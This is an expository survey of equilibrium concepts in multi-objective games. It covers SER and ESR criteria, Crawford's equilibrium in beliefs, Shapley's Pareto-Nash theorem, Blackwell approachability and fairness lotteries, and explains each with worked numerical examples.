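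When a trade-off game belongs to a class whose games always have a pure equilibrium, quasiconvex utility guarantees that it also has an SER equilibrium. Congestion games are one such class, as Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973. In these games, the payoff from using a road or another shared resource depends only on how many players use it.

If the algorithm finds nothing, mixed equilibria may still exist. They are rare when utility is strictly quasiconvex, because a player will then mix only between actions with identical average payoff vectors. In the matching-pennies example, a player's actions never have identical average payoff vectors, so the empty result correctly shows that there is no SER equilibrium.

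In general, the question is much harder. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2015) studies players who want to minimise their average cost plus the variance of that cost. SER can describe these players if an outcome that costs c has the vector (c, c²). When the average vector is (x, y), the variance is y − x², so the player minimises x + y − x², which is the same as maximising the convex function x² − x − y.

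Mavronicolas and Monien prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, even with only two players. No known algorithm answers the question quickly for all large games, even when the payoffs are small numbers. The proof uses Vincent Crawford's earlier example of a small game without an equilibrium. For two players with convex utility functions, listing the pure equilibria is easy, but determining whether a mixed one exists can be very hard.

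#### When payoffs are uncertain

All these results about pure equilibria require deterministic payoffs. Suppose a player whose utility is the sum of the squared payoffs can choose between a safe option that always pays (1.2, 1.2) and a risky one that pays (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. The safe option is worth 2.88 under both criteria, while the risky one is worth 4 under ESR and only 2 under SER. The best single action therefore depends on the criterion, even though the utility function is quasiconvex.

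The existence results also hold when payoffs are random. Under ESR, the analyst can fill each cell of the trade-off game with the players' average utilities, and under SER, the analyst can fill each cell of the original table with the average payoff vectors.

### Games that last several steps

Lin and colleagues extend these questions to games in which several players act over a fixed number of steps and their actions affect the next state. If players apply their utility functions to each step's reward and add up the results, every reward becomes a number and an equilibrium always exists. An analyst can find one by working backwards from the last step and solving an ordinary game in each state. If players instead apply their utility functions to their total rewards over the whole game, the same method works once the state records what each player has earned so far.

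Games with several steps may have no SER equilibrium, because they include one-step games as a special case, and some of those have none. But if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, an SER equilibrium exists in longer games too, because we can rewrite a longer game as a very large one-shot game. Each action in the one-shot game is a complete plan without randomisation, and the payoff table lists the average payoff vectors for each combination of the players' plans.

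Lin and colleagues also object that another strategy can dominate an ESR equilibrium on average, even if utility is concave and strictly increasing. Similarly, the patient does best to choose the certain treatment even though the other treatment has a better average in both objectives. This is a good reason for someone who cares about averages not to use ESR, but it isn't a problem for someone who cares about each outcome.

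### Players who follow different criteria

Players in the same game may use different criteria. The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues describes one commuter who wants to stay within a monthly travel budget and be on time at least 75% of the time, and another who can't be late on any day. SER fits the first commuter and ESR fits the second, and the two may well be in the same game, for example if they share a taxi.

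Röpke and colleagues define an equilibrium for such mixed groups as a combination of strategies in which no player can improve by their own criterion. In their example, a resident of an apartment building and an athlete share a small gym, where each can do cardio or lift weights. The vectors measure gains in fitness and strength, and the resident's vector is listed first. Training is less effective if both want the same equipment.

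| | Athlete: cardio | Athlete: lifting |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident: cardio** | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
| **Resident: lifting** | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

The resident comes only occasionally, cares about each workout and has the utility x² + y. Cardio is better for the resident whatever the athlete does, with 17 against 5 if the athlete does cardio and 26 against 4 if the athlete lifts. The athlete trains regularly, cares about the average and has the product as a utility function. If the athlete does cardio with probability x, the score is

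(1 + 3x)(4 − 3x),

which is highest at x = ½. In the only equilibrium, the resident always does cardio and the athlete divides the time evenly between the two, for an average of (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25.

Using ESR for both players would hide the value of this routine. In the trade-off game, cardio, lifting and any mix of the two are all worth 4 to the athlete when the resident does cardio. Always doing cardio and always lifting would both count as equilibria, although neither gives the athlete a balanced routine. The athlete's best cell in this game is worth only 5.

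When payoffs are deterministic, the results for pure equilibria also hold in groups where some players use SER and others use ESR. A pure equilibrium under SER remains an equilibrium if some or all players use ESR instead. If all utility functions are quasiconvex, the pure equilibria are the same whichever criterion each player uses, so an analyst can find them without knowing the players' criteria.

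The existence proof also extends to these groups. An ESR player's score is a weighted average over that player's own actions, so it is continuous and quasiconcave in the player's strategy for any utility function. An equilibrium therefore exists if the SER players' utility functions are continuous and quasiconcave. In the gym, only the athlete's utility function has to meet this condition. That function is a product, and it meets the condition because no payoff is negative.

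## Whether it is rational to judge a strategy by its average payoffs

In the shared gym, the athlete's even split between cardio and lifting is worth 6.25 under SER, although each single workout is worth only 4. Critics object that a random mix shouldn't be worth more than its best result. Their objection relies on independence, one of the four axioms behind expected utility.

A commuter whose utility is the minimum of her two payoffs again values both A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10) at 0. By independence, someone who is indifferent between A and C is also indifferent between "A on heads, C on tails" and "A on heads, A on tails". The second gamble is just A, so the first should also be worth 0, but SER values it at 5 because its average payoffs are (5, 5). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares independence to a cancellation law, because any result that two gambles share drops out of the comparison.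 SER breaks this law because getting comfort instead of speed on tails raises the minimum of the averages only if heads gives speed.

### A choice made once

If the commuter travels only once, she ends up with a ride worth 0, whichever way the coin lands. She will also want to change her plan, because another toss is worth 5 again. If she tosses whenever a toss looks better than what she has, she never leaves home. Someone else can also exploit her:

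1. She starts with B and accepts an offer to exchange it for a toss between A and C, because 5 is more than 4.
2. The coin lands, and she has A or C. She accepts an offer to exchange it for (3, 3), because 3 is more than 0.
3. She ends up with (3, 3), which is worse in both objectives than the ride she started with.

*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) reports a general result of this kind by the economist Jerry Green. People with quasiconvex preferences over gambles keep to their plans, but others can usually be led through a series of trades that leaves them with a dominated result. This is awkward for SER, because the existence theorem for games requires quasiconcave utility. Except for functions that are both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, such as weighted sums, the utility functions that guarantee an equilibrium leave people open to this exploitation.

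The commuter can avoid the trap if she keeps counting the outcome the coin ruled out. After the coin lands on A, she still averages each option with C. Keeping A gives (5, 5), worth 5, and switching to (3, 3) gives (1.5, 6.5), worth 1.5, so she keeps A. Her choices are consistent, but on a single trip she accepts a ride worth 0 because of a comfortable ride that never happened. Epstein and Segal (1992) discuss such a rule for public decisions in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, and find it much more convincing for a society than for an individual.

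### Many rounds

Röpke and colleagues give three reasons for using SER in games: it is common in single-agent work, Pareto-Nash equilibria already rely on average vectors, and some players care about their average payoffs. The first two explain why researchers study SER, but only the third answers the charge that using it is irrational.

If a strategy runs many times and its payoffs accumulate, the player is valuing a realised average and hardly gambling. Epstein and Segal explain why the independence axiom doesn't apply to such averages. Someone who likes a bottle of wine and a steak equally may not care which one a coin toss selects, but needn't be indifferent between a whole steak and half a steak with half a bottle of wine. The axiom is plausible for coin tosses because heads and tails can't both happen, but over 100 days the player gets both the fast rides and the comfortable ones.

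Repetition also protects the commuter from the exploitative trades. If 50 of her 100 rides are A and 50 are C, exchanging one A for (3, 3) changes her average from (5, 5) to (4.93, 5.03), so she refuses. If she had already had too many fast rides, she would accept, but the exchange would then make her better off.

In games, as with a single decision maker, repetition justifies judging a strategy by its average payoffs only if the payoffs also accumulate. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) takes this condition from a survey by Roijers and colleagues. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) chooses SER because its players interact repeatedly, which justifies the choice only if their payoffs add up.

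The defence fails in most games that people play only once. Commuter X, for example, wants to minimise the larger of average cost and average travel time. If Y takes the train, X's best response under SER is to take the taxi with probability 5/7. But if X travels once and the random draw selects the train, X faces 30 units of time, while the taxi would cost only 20. X will ignore the draw unless something enforces it. Crawford points out that any mixed strategy assumes a commitment to follow the draw. An expected-utility maximiser loses nothing by following it, because she is indifferent between the actions she mixes. A single round can still produce a real average if a player uses the same strategy against many opponents at once, as a company might with thousands of customers.

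Opponents who adapt between rounds cause a different problem. In the game without an SER equilibrium, X can double the utility it gets from the fifty-fifty mix by always playing A, as long as Y keeps mixing. But Y will soon notice and always play B, which leaves X with (1, 0). Its utility is 1, slightly less than that of the mix. The deviation that rules out an equilibrium therefore makes X worse off against an observant opponent.

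Memory can also help both players. In the game where (B, B) pays (−10, 0), the symmetric SER equilibrium is worth about 0.2 to each. If both play A in odd rounds and only one plays B in even rounds, they never reach (B, B) and average (0.5, 0.5), which is worth 0.3. An SER equilibrium calculated from the table describes repeated play only if nobody reacts to earlier rounds, for instance because they face a new opponent each round.

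### Players who dislike randomising

Crawford studied what happens to Nash equilibrium when players violate independence. In his example, two players each choose between two actions. The column player pays the row player a if both choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise, where a and b are positive and different. As in the game from Röpke and colleagues, no pair of single actions is stable, so an equilibrium would require both players to mix. A player with strictly quasiconvex preferences won't mix, so the game has no Nash equilibrium if even one player has such preferences.

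If a equals b, an equilibrium does exist. When one player mixes evenly, the other faces the same chances of each payment whatever they do, so they add no risk by mixing too.

Crawford's solution starts from the observation that a player can know her own action while others are unsure of it. In an equilibrium in beliefs, only the players' beliefs about each other are random. Let P be Y's belief about X's action and Q be X's belief about Y's. The pair is an equilibrium in beliefs if

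P is a weighted average of X's best responses to Q, and

Q is a weighted average of Y's best responses to P.

A Nash equilibrium requires P and Q to be best responses themselves. If preferences are quasiconcave, any weighted average of best responses is also a best response, so the two concepts coincide, but otherwise they can differ.

Crawford proved that an equilibrium in beliefs exists in every finite game with continuous preferences. The proof modifies each player's preferences to make them quasiconcave, applies a standard existence theorem to the new game, and shows that its Nash equilibria are the original game's equilibria in beliefs. The argument also covers vector payoffs, so every multi-objective normal-form game with continuous utility functions has an equilibrium in beliefs under SER, even if it has no Nash equilibrium.

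In the game from Röpke and colleagues, each player believes the other is equally likely to play A or B. X then expects an average of (1.5, 0) from A and (0, 1.5) from B. Both are worth 2.25 to X, so X can pick either and has no reason to mix. Y's position is similar.

This makes sense if X meets a different Y each day, and half of them always play A while the other half always play B. X's average over many days is then (1.5, 0), even though nobody randomises. But if X faces the same Y every day, X's average from A is (2, 0) if that Y always plays A, and (1, 0) if that Y always plays B. X never gets the average that made both actions look equally good, and can soon tell which Y is playing. Equilibrium in beliefs therefore solves the existence problem better for large populations than for two players who meet repeatedly.

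People don't consistently dislike randomising. Crawford cites an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which participants ranked two lotteries and a random mix of them. 45% of the rankings were inconsistent with independence. Of these, 59% fitted a taste for mixing and 41% an aversion to it. Later experiments also found a roughly even split, so it isn't safe to assume either attitude when modelling human players.

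### How rare equilibria become, and how hard to find

Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, showed that examples like Crawford's aren't rare. They studied games between two players who each want a high average payoff and a low variance. If the payoffs are drawn independently from continuous distributions, the probability that the game has an equilibrium in which either player mixes is zero.

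The reason is that there are more equations than unknowns. A player who mixes k actions must get the same average and the same variance from each, which gives 2(k − 1) equations. If the opponent mixes no more than k actions, the opponent has at most k − 1 probabilities to adjust. A similar count explains why mixed SER equilibria are rare when utility is strictly quasiconvex.

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, reached a similar conclusion and noted that only about 63% of games have a pure equilibrium. The rest have no equilibrium at all for such players. They also argued that it is computationally hard to tell which games have an equilibrium, but later acknowledged gaps in their proof. Mavronicolas and Monien proved this hardness result for two players, and for games where many players each choose between two actions.

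A game can still have an equilibrium when players violate independence. Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer (2002) proved in *Choice-Nash Equilibria* that one exists even if players' choices don't follow from any preference ranking, as long as each player's acceptable choices always form a set without gaps and vary continuously with what the others do.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Brautbar and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium always exists for players who dislike randomising, because the mediator randomises for them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and can swerve or drive on. With a small penalty for variance, one correlated equilibrium has each driver independently drive on a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 5.06. A mediator who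 never tells both to drive on can raise the average to 5.4 and cut the variance from 4.6 to 3.0.

Under SER, the result depends on whether players average before or after they receive the mediator's signal. Suppose the mediator tosses a separate fair coin for each player in the game without an SER equilibrium. If X judges each signal separately, obeying is worth 2.25 and X can't do better. If X averages over all signals, obeying is worth the same as the fifty-fifty mix, and X prefers always playing A. Rădulescu and colleagues define both versions and show that an equilibrium need not exist when players average over all signals.

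### Tossing a coin for a kidney

Ethicists and economists have a similar dispute about fairness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected with a case of one indivisible good and two people. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses the example of a kidney that two patients need equally.

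Giving it to the first patient produces (1, 0), and tossing a coin produces (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both results are equally good, so by independence the toss is no better than choosing the first patient. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance. If we measure welfare by the product of the two shares, the toss's expected shares of (½, ½) are worth ¼, while both final allocations are worth 0. Judging expected shares corresponds to SER, and judging final shares to ESR. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, call these the ex ante and ex post views and also discuss compromises between them.

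Harsanyi replied that if a toss is fairer than a direct choice, the planner should toss again after seeing the result, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that the loser has already had a fair chance, so the two claims are no longer equal. In their example, a planner divides one unit of health and two units of money between two people, and welfare is the product of their utilities. Either person gets a utility of 10 from the health, 2 from one unit of money, and 3 from two units. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and split the money equally. But once someone has won the health, a planner who ignores the toss will give all the money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. A planner who still counts the other possible result will keep the equal split.

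Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the lottery of birth. Few people would want to reassign everyone's genes at random, for example. Epstein and Segal reply that genes were already assigned by chance, so a second lottery adds nothing. This answers the example, but it means that a planner has to know which past accidents count as fair chances.

Epstein and Segal show that a taste for fair lotteries can be as systematic as Harsanyi's theory. They replace independence with two conditions. The first is that if two options are equally good for society but individuals disagree about which is better, tossing a fair coin between them is better than choosing either. The second is that if two options are equally good for society, a lottery between them with odds of 2 to 1 is as good as one with odds of 1 to 2. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences,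 these conditions imply that welfare is a quadratic, strictly quasiconcave function of individual utilities. For example, welfare could be the product of two people's utilities, but not the minimum.

Defenders of expected utility can also accept the coin toss if they describe the outcomes more fully. The philosopher John Broome suggested counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome, so that winning a kidney by lottery differs from being given it by an official's choice. Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree, but warn that it is unclear how to redescribe outcomes without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which chances themselves can have value. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, the toss has a total value of 1.2, compared with 1 for a direct choice.

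Lotteries can also be useful to someone who cares only about final results. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded boat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to prevent favouritism.

The mathematical parallel with SER and ESR is exact if each objective is one person's utility. A taxi program that serves two groups of passengers comes close to this. If the objectives are speed and comfort, the fairness argument doesn't apply, because comfort isn't a person who can be owed a fair chance. Nor does the main defence of SER apply to the kidney, because there is only one kidney and nobody receives the average share.

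Another difference is that each person's utility in Harsanyi's theorem already reflects that person's attitude to risk, so averaging it over outcomes is correct by construction. Minutes and euros don't reflect attitudes to risk, and a commuter may not regard an even chance of 0 or 60 minutes' delay as equivalent to 30 minutes for certain. Finally, members of a society may disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that the ex ante and ex post views then conflict even with Harsanyi's weighted sum, whereas SER and ESR always agree for a single decision maker with linear utility.

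### How to settle a particular case

To choose a criterion, an analyst can ask the user to imagine that the draw has already happened. Suppose the commuter drew (10, 0) and can exchange it for (3, 3). If she would make the exchange regardless of how her other rides went, she cares about each ride, and ESR is the right criterion. If she would refuse because tomorrow's ride may be more comfortable, the analyst should ask over what period her rides offset each other and check that it includes enough rides for the average to stabilize. If people refuse to reverse a draw because everyone had a fair chance, as the kidney patients might, the analyst can add that chance to the payoff vector as a separate objective.

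In a game, the analyst must also find out whether the players can commit to a random draw and whether their opponents react to earlier rounds. Records of past play can help with the second question. If Y's choices change after X has repeated an action several times, the analyst should model the whole sequence of rounds, with payoffs adding up across them, rather than look for an SER equilibrium in the single-round table.

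## Games in which the players' utility functions are unknown

An analyst who knows every player's utility function and criterion can look for the equilibria described so far. But in many conflicts, no player can state how much of one objective they would give up for another, let alone how much their opponent would.

Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, describe how Rigby's operations research group analysed a combat situation in which one side moved its forces and the other tried to stop it. Each pair of strategies led to a delay and to losses. Both would matter in a later battle, so some exchange rate between them had to exist, but the group's attempts to estimate it failed completely. The group instead assumed several arbitrary rates and solved the resulting ordinary games, which Rigby considered an unsatisfactory expedient. The problem then reached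 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, analysed games whose payoffs consist of things like men, ships and money, with unknown relative values.

An invented example has the same structure. Every day a convoy takes a northern or a southern route, and a defender guards one of them. If they choose the same route, the convoy is delayed for some number of hours and loses some trucks. The defender wants both numbers to be high, and the convoy wants both to be low.

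| (hours, trucks) | Convoy: north | Convoy: south |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender: north** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Defender: south** | (0, 0) | (1, 4) |

Shapley defined two kinds of equilibrium for such games. In a strong equilibrium, also called a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, neither player can reach a dominating average payoff vector by changing only their own strategy. In a weak equilibrium, neither player can improve every component at once by such a change. Every strong equilibrium is therefore also a weak one.

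Suppose the defender guards the north with probability 0.8. The convoy's average time and losses are then (3.2, 0.8) on the northern route and (0.2, 0.8) on the southern route. Going south saves time without changing the losses, so against this defense the convoy never goes north in a strong equilibrium, but it can in a weak one. If the defender guards the north with probability 0.5, the averages are (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), and neither route dominates.

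### Every equilibrium comes from some weights

Shapley proved that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of certain ordinary games. In each of these games, the first player receives **α** · A and the second receives −**β** · A, where A is the table of vectors and **α** and **β** are the players' weights. The strong equilibria are the Nash equilibria of at least one of these games in which every weight is positive. The weak equilibria are the Nash equilibria of at least one in which no weight is negative and each player has at least one positive weight.

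The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose the weights are positive and the players are in a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game. A deviation to a dominating vector would raise that player's weighted sum, which is impossible, so the equilibrium is strong. If some weights are zero, a deviation that improves every component would still raise the sum, so the equilibrium is at least weak.
2. For the converse, keep the opponent's strategy fixed. The average vectors that a player can reach by mixing actions form a convex set with flat sides. Add to this set every vector that is worse than one of its members.
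3. In a weak equilibrium, the current vector is on the edge of the enlarged set. With two objectives, there is a straight line through it that has the whole set on one side. The coefficients of this line are the player's weights. None can be negative, because the set extends without limit towards worse vectors.
4. In a strong equilibrium, the line can be tilted until every weight is positive. This works because the set has flat sides. On a round disc, for example, no vector dominates the point (1, 0), but only the weights (1, 0) select it.
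5. The same argument gives the other player's weights.

In the convoy game, let w be a player's weight on an hour of delay and 1 − w the weight on a truck. An interception in the north is then worth 1 + 3w and one in the south 4 − 3w. In equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between the routes:

probability that the defender guards the north = (4 − 3w_convoy)/5

probability that the convoy goes north = (4 − 3w_defender)/5.

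As the weights rise from 0 to 1, both probabilities fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The weak equilibria therefore fill a square that covers 36% of all pairs of mixed strategies, and the strong ones fill the same square without its edges. Guarding the north 90% of the time is not part of an equilibrium for any weights, because the southern route would then be better for the convoy in both respects.

The players in this game have opposite interests in every component, but they can still prefer the same outcome if their weights differ. Suppose the defender gives delay a weight of 0.8 and the convoy gives it 0.2. The defender values an interception in the north at 3.4 and one in the south at 1.6. The convoy counts them as losses of 1.6 and 3.4, so both sides prefer the interception in the north. The weighted game is zero-sum when the players have the same weights, but not here. Finding all the equilibria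 of a zero-sum vector game therefore also requires solving general-sum games.

Shapley noted that the theorem also holds for general-sum vector games, even if the two players' vectors measure different things. He thought the arguments for a noncooperative solution were weaker for these games. In *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* (2005), Roemer extended the concept to general games and interpreted each player as an organisation. Each component of an organisation's payoff belongs to an internal faction, such as a wing of a political party, and the factions may bargain over what the organisation does.

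The theorem depends on Shapley's assumption that players value mixtures linearly, which makes a lottery over vectors equivalent to its average vector. Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, objects to the consequences with an example in which a single player chooses among (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). No single action dominates (2, 2), but an even mix of the other two does, because it averages (2.5, 2.5). An equilibrium among single actions can therefore stop being one when mixing is allowed.

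Ismaili proposes that a mixed strategy may use any action that no other single action dominates, given the other players' strategies. This readmits (2, 2), which a risk-averse player may well want. But the definition still averages payoffs over the other players' choices. If an action gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) depending on an opponent's coin toss, its average is (5, 5), so the definition still excludes an action that always gives (4, 4).

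### Equilibria in games with several steps

Lin and colleagues extend Shapley's results to games with several steps, known as Markov games. To show that a Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists, they give each player any positive weights and solve the weighted game backwards from the last step. This gives a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game, which is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the vector game by the first step of Shapley's argument.

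The converse is harder to prove, because changing an action early on also changes which states come later, so a player's average payoffs aren't linear in the policy's probabilities. Lin and colleagues therefore describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, as in planning under SER. If the other players' policies are fixed, the attainable average vectors then form a set with flat sides, as in a one-shot game. So the Pareto-Nash equilibria of a Markov game are again exactly the Nash equilibria of its versions with positive weights.

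Lin and colleagues also measure how far a combination of policies is from a weak equilibrium. If **d** is the vector of gains from a deviation, the gap is

max over players and deviations of minⱼ dⱼ.

The gap is the largest amount by which some player can improve all objectives at once, and it is zero exactly at a weak equilibrium. Suppose the defender guards the north with probability 0.9 and the convoy goes north half the time. The convoy's average cost is (1.85, 0.65), and always going south would lower it to (0.1, 0.4). This saves 1.75 hours and 0.25 trucks, and the smaller of these gains is 0.25. The defender can't improve both objectives, so the gap is 0.25.

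For any set of weights, the gap is at most the largest gain from deviating in the game with those weights. With equal weights, for example, the convoy would gain 1. An approximate Nash equilibrium for one set of weights is therefore also an approximate weak equilibrium. If the game is known, linear programming can compute the gap exactly.

A small gap doesn't always mean that a player has little to gain. The gap can be zero even when a player could improve one objective without worsening the other, such as by moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0), because the second objective doesn't improve. The gap also depends on the units. If every truck carries ten soldiers and the analyst counts soldiers instead of trucks, the same deviation saves 1.75 hours and 2.5 soldiers, so the gap rises to 1.75.

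#### Learning before anyone states the weights

The transition probabilities and reward vectors of a game don't depend on anyone's weights, so a program can learn them first. Lin and colleagues propose two phases:

1. All players explore together. They ignore the real rewards and receive a bonus for trying combinations of actions whose results are still uncertain.
2. Whenever someone supplies weights for the players, the program finds a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game in the learned model, without collecting more data.

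With S states, H steps and A combinations of actions, the number of practice runs needed for a gap of at most ε grows like H⁴S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability, the guarantee holds for all possible weights at once, including weights that someone chooses after seeing the data. Lin and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for learning with a single known set of weights.

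But A grows exponentially with the number of players, and halving ε requires four times as many runs. The method also requires central control of the exploration and an exact solver for general-sum games. It applies only to linear utility functions.

The experiments used four simulated games with two players and two objectives. Each game had a valuable option that players rarely find by chance. In the traffic game, for example, a junction has to keep the main road green for 20 steps before traffic flows much faster. The table compares exploration guided by the bonus with random exploration in the first phase. Each figure is the average of the largest gain from deviating that the researchers' search found for either player, so lower is better.

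| Game | Guided | Random | Guided, option easy to find | Random, option easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 10.5 | 26.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Traffic lights | 7.1 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Resource race | 3.1 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Guided exploration helped a lot when the valuable option was hard to find and made no clear difference otherwise. The players in these tests learned separately instead of using an exact solver, so the gains they could still make by deviating don't contradict the theorem.

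### Steering the average whatever the opponent does

A player who knows nothing about the opponent's utility may not want to rely on an equilibrium. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, asked what such a player can guarantee. In a zero-sum game with single-number payoffs, the minimax theorem shows that some mixed strategy secures the game's value against any opponent. When payoffs are vectors, the player instead picks a set S of acceptable vectors and tries to get the payoff into it.

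A player may be unable to guarantee a payoff in the target set in one round. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which the player and the opponent each choose a number between 0 and 1, x and y respectively, and the payoff is (x, y). The target set is the diagonal, where x = y. A player who saw y first could match it, but no single x matches every y. If the game repeats, however, the player can copy the opponent's previous number. After n rounds, the averages of x and y then differ by at most 1/n.

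A set is approachable if the player has a way of adapting to past rounds that brings the average payoff vector arbitrarily close to the set in the long run, whatever the opponent does. For a closed convex set, Blackwell's theorem gives two equivalent tests. In the first, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player must have a response whose average payoff is in S. The second looks at one direction **u** at a time. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) gives it in this form: for every **u**, the player has an action a such that

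⟨**u**, f(a, b)⟩ ≤ σ_S(**u**) for every action b of the opponent.

Here f is the payoff vector, ⟨**u**, f⟩ is its weighted sum with weights **u**, and σ_S(**u**) is the highest such sum over S. Actions may include mixed strategies. Each choice of **u** gives a game whose payoff is a single number, so the player only has to solve these weighted games.

In the convoy game, a defender who always uses the same mix can guarantee an average of at most 0.5 in both objectives, by guarding each route half the time. If the convoy always goes south, the average is (0.5, 2). By adapting, the defender can raise the guarantee to 0.8 in both. The second test confirms this, because with weight w on delay the defender can secure a weighted sum of

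(1 + 3w)(4 − 3w)/5,

which is 0.8 at w = 0 and w = 1 and higher in between. Blackwell's strategy works as follows:

1. Compare the average so far with the target of (0.8, 0.8). If it meets the target in both objectives, guard either route.
2. Otherwise, let w be delay's share of the total shortfall, and guard the north with probability (4 − 3w)/5.

If only delay is below its target, the defender guards the north with probability 0.2, and the expected delay that day is 0.8 hours whichever way the convoy goes. If only losses are below their target, the probability is 0.8, and the expected loss is 0.8 trucks. A run of bad luck can still push the average below the target, but in general the average's expected distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n.

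The defender can't guarantee more than this, because the convoy can keep its average losses at 0.8 trucks by going north 80% of the time, whatever the defender does. Blackwell proved that for any closed convex set, if the player can't approach the set, the opponent can keep the average payoff away from it.

The guarantee requires no weights for either side and no assumption that the convoy acts sensibly, but it is conservative. In the equilibrium where both sides have equal weights, the average is (1.25, 1.25). The defender also has to observe the results of past rounds and care about the average.

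Approachability is also useful outside conflicts. Abernethy and colleagues proved that any approachability algorithm can be efficiently converted into a no-regret algorithm, and vice versa. In the long run, a no-regret algorithm does about as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Abernethy and colleagues used these conversions to build the first efficient method for calibrated forecasting. For example, if rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

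### How these solutions relate to known utilities

If every player's utility function is strictly increasing, every SER equilibrium is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because a player who could move to an average payoff that dominates the current one would gain utility by doing so. The minimum isn't strictly increasing, so a player whose utility is the minimum of the payoffs may stay at (2, 2) when (3, 2) is available.

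A Pareto-Nash equilibrium need not be an SER equilibrium. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists, but the game in which both players' utility is the sum of squares has no SER equilibrium. In that game, whatever the other player does, one of a player's two actions gives an average payoff on the first axis and the other gives one on the second, so no strategy dominates another. Every combination of strategies is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, but in each one some player would want to switch. Shapley's theorem guarantees only that a Pareto-Nash equilibrium is stable for some linear utility functions, which may be very different from those of the actual players.

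Under ESR, a player may even choose something that isn't a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The earlier choice between a certain (4, 4) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is a one-player game. The toss's average payoff of (5, 5) dominates (4, 4), so only the toss is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. But a player who applies the minimum to each outcome prefers (4, 4). So does a player with the strictly increasing utility √x + √y, which is 4 for the certain payoff and averages about 3.16 for the toss. An analyst who uses Pareto-Nash equilibria to cover all possible preferences will miss the best choice for such players.

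This problem disappears when nobody randomises and payoffs are certain. Ismaili points out that every equilibrium is then also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, whichever strictly increasing utility functions the players have.

#### Stable outcomes that are not efficient

*Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games* (Mannion and Rădulescu, 2023) compares SER equilibria with the Pareto front of everything the players could achieve together. In the game it studies, both players receive the same vector.

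| | Y: left | Y: right |
|---|---|---|
| **X: left** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **X: right** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

A numerical search covered 101 weights and 101 mixed strategies for each player. With linear utility, every combination of weights had at least one equilibrium on the Pareto front. With utilities of the form x^w · y^(1−w), some combinations had none. The paper presents this as numerical evidence and leaves a proof for later, but a direct calculation confirms that some combinations have none. Suppose X cares only about the second objective and Y has w = 0.58. In the only equilibrium, X always chooses right and Y chooses left with probability 0.45, for an average payoff of (1.45, 2.10). If X chose left 16% of the time and Y 39% of the time, the average payoff would be about (1.452, 2.122), which is better in both objectives. But X would then switch to always choosing right, which raises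 the second objective to 2.22.

Mannion and Rădulescu argue that their results support the utility-based approach, since a search limited to the joint front may never find a stable outcome. They are right about the joint front, but the results don't count against Pareto-Nash equilibria. The outcome with average payoffs (1.45, 2.10) is one, because neither player can improve one objective by deviating alone without lowering the other. Ordinary games also have inefficient equilibria, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players would be better off if they could commit to cooperating. The joint front is useful for players who can make binding agreements, but players who can't make them need to know which outcomes are stable against individual deviations.

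### Too many equilibria to guide play

Games often have so many Pareto-Nash equilibria that the concept doesn't help players choose a strategy. In the game between two commuters, every combination of taxi and train is an equilibrium. Ismaili gives an example with randomly chosen payoffs in which five shops each choose between two activities and care about both revenue and the natural resources that remain. Of the 32 combinations of activities, 13 are equilibria.

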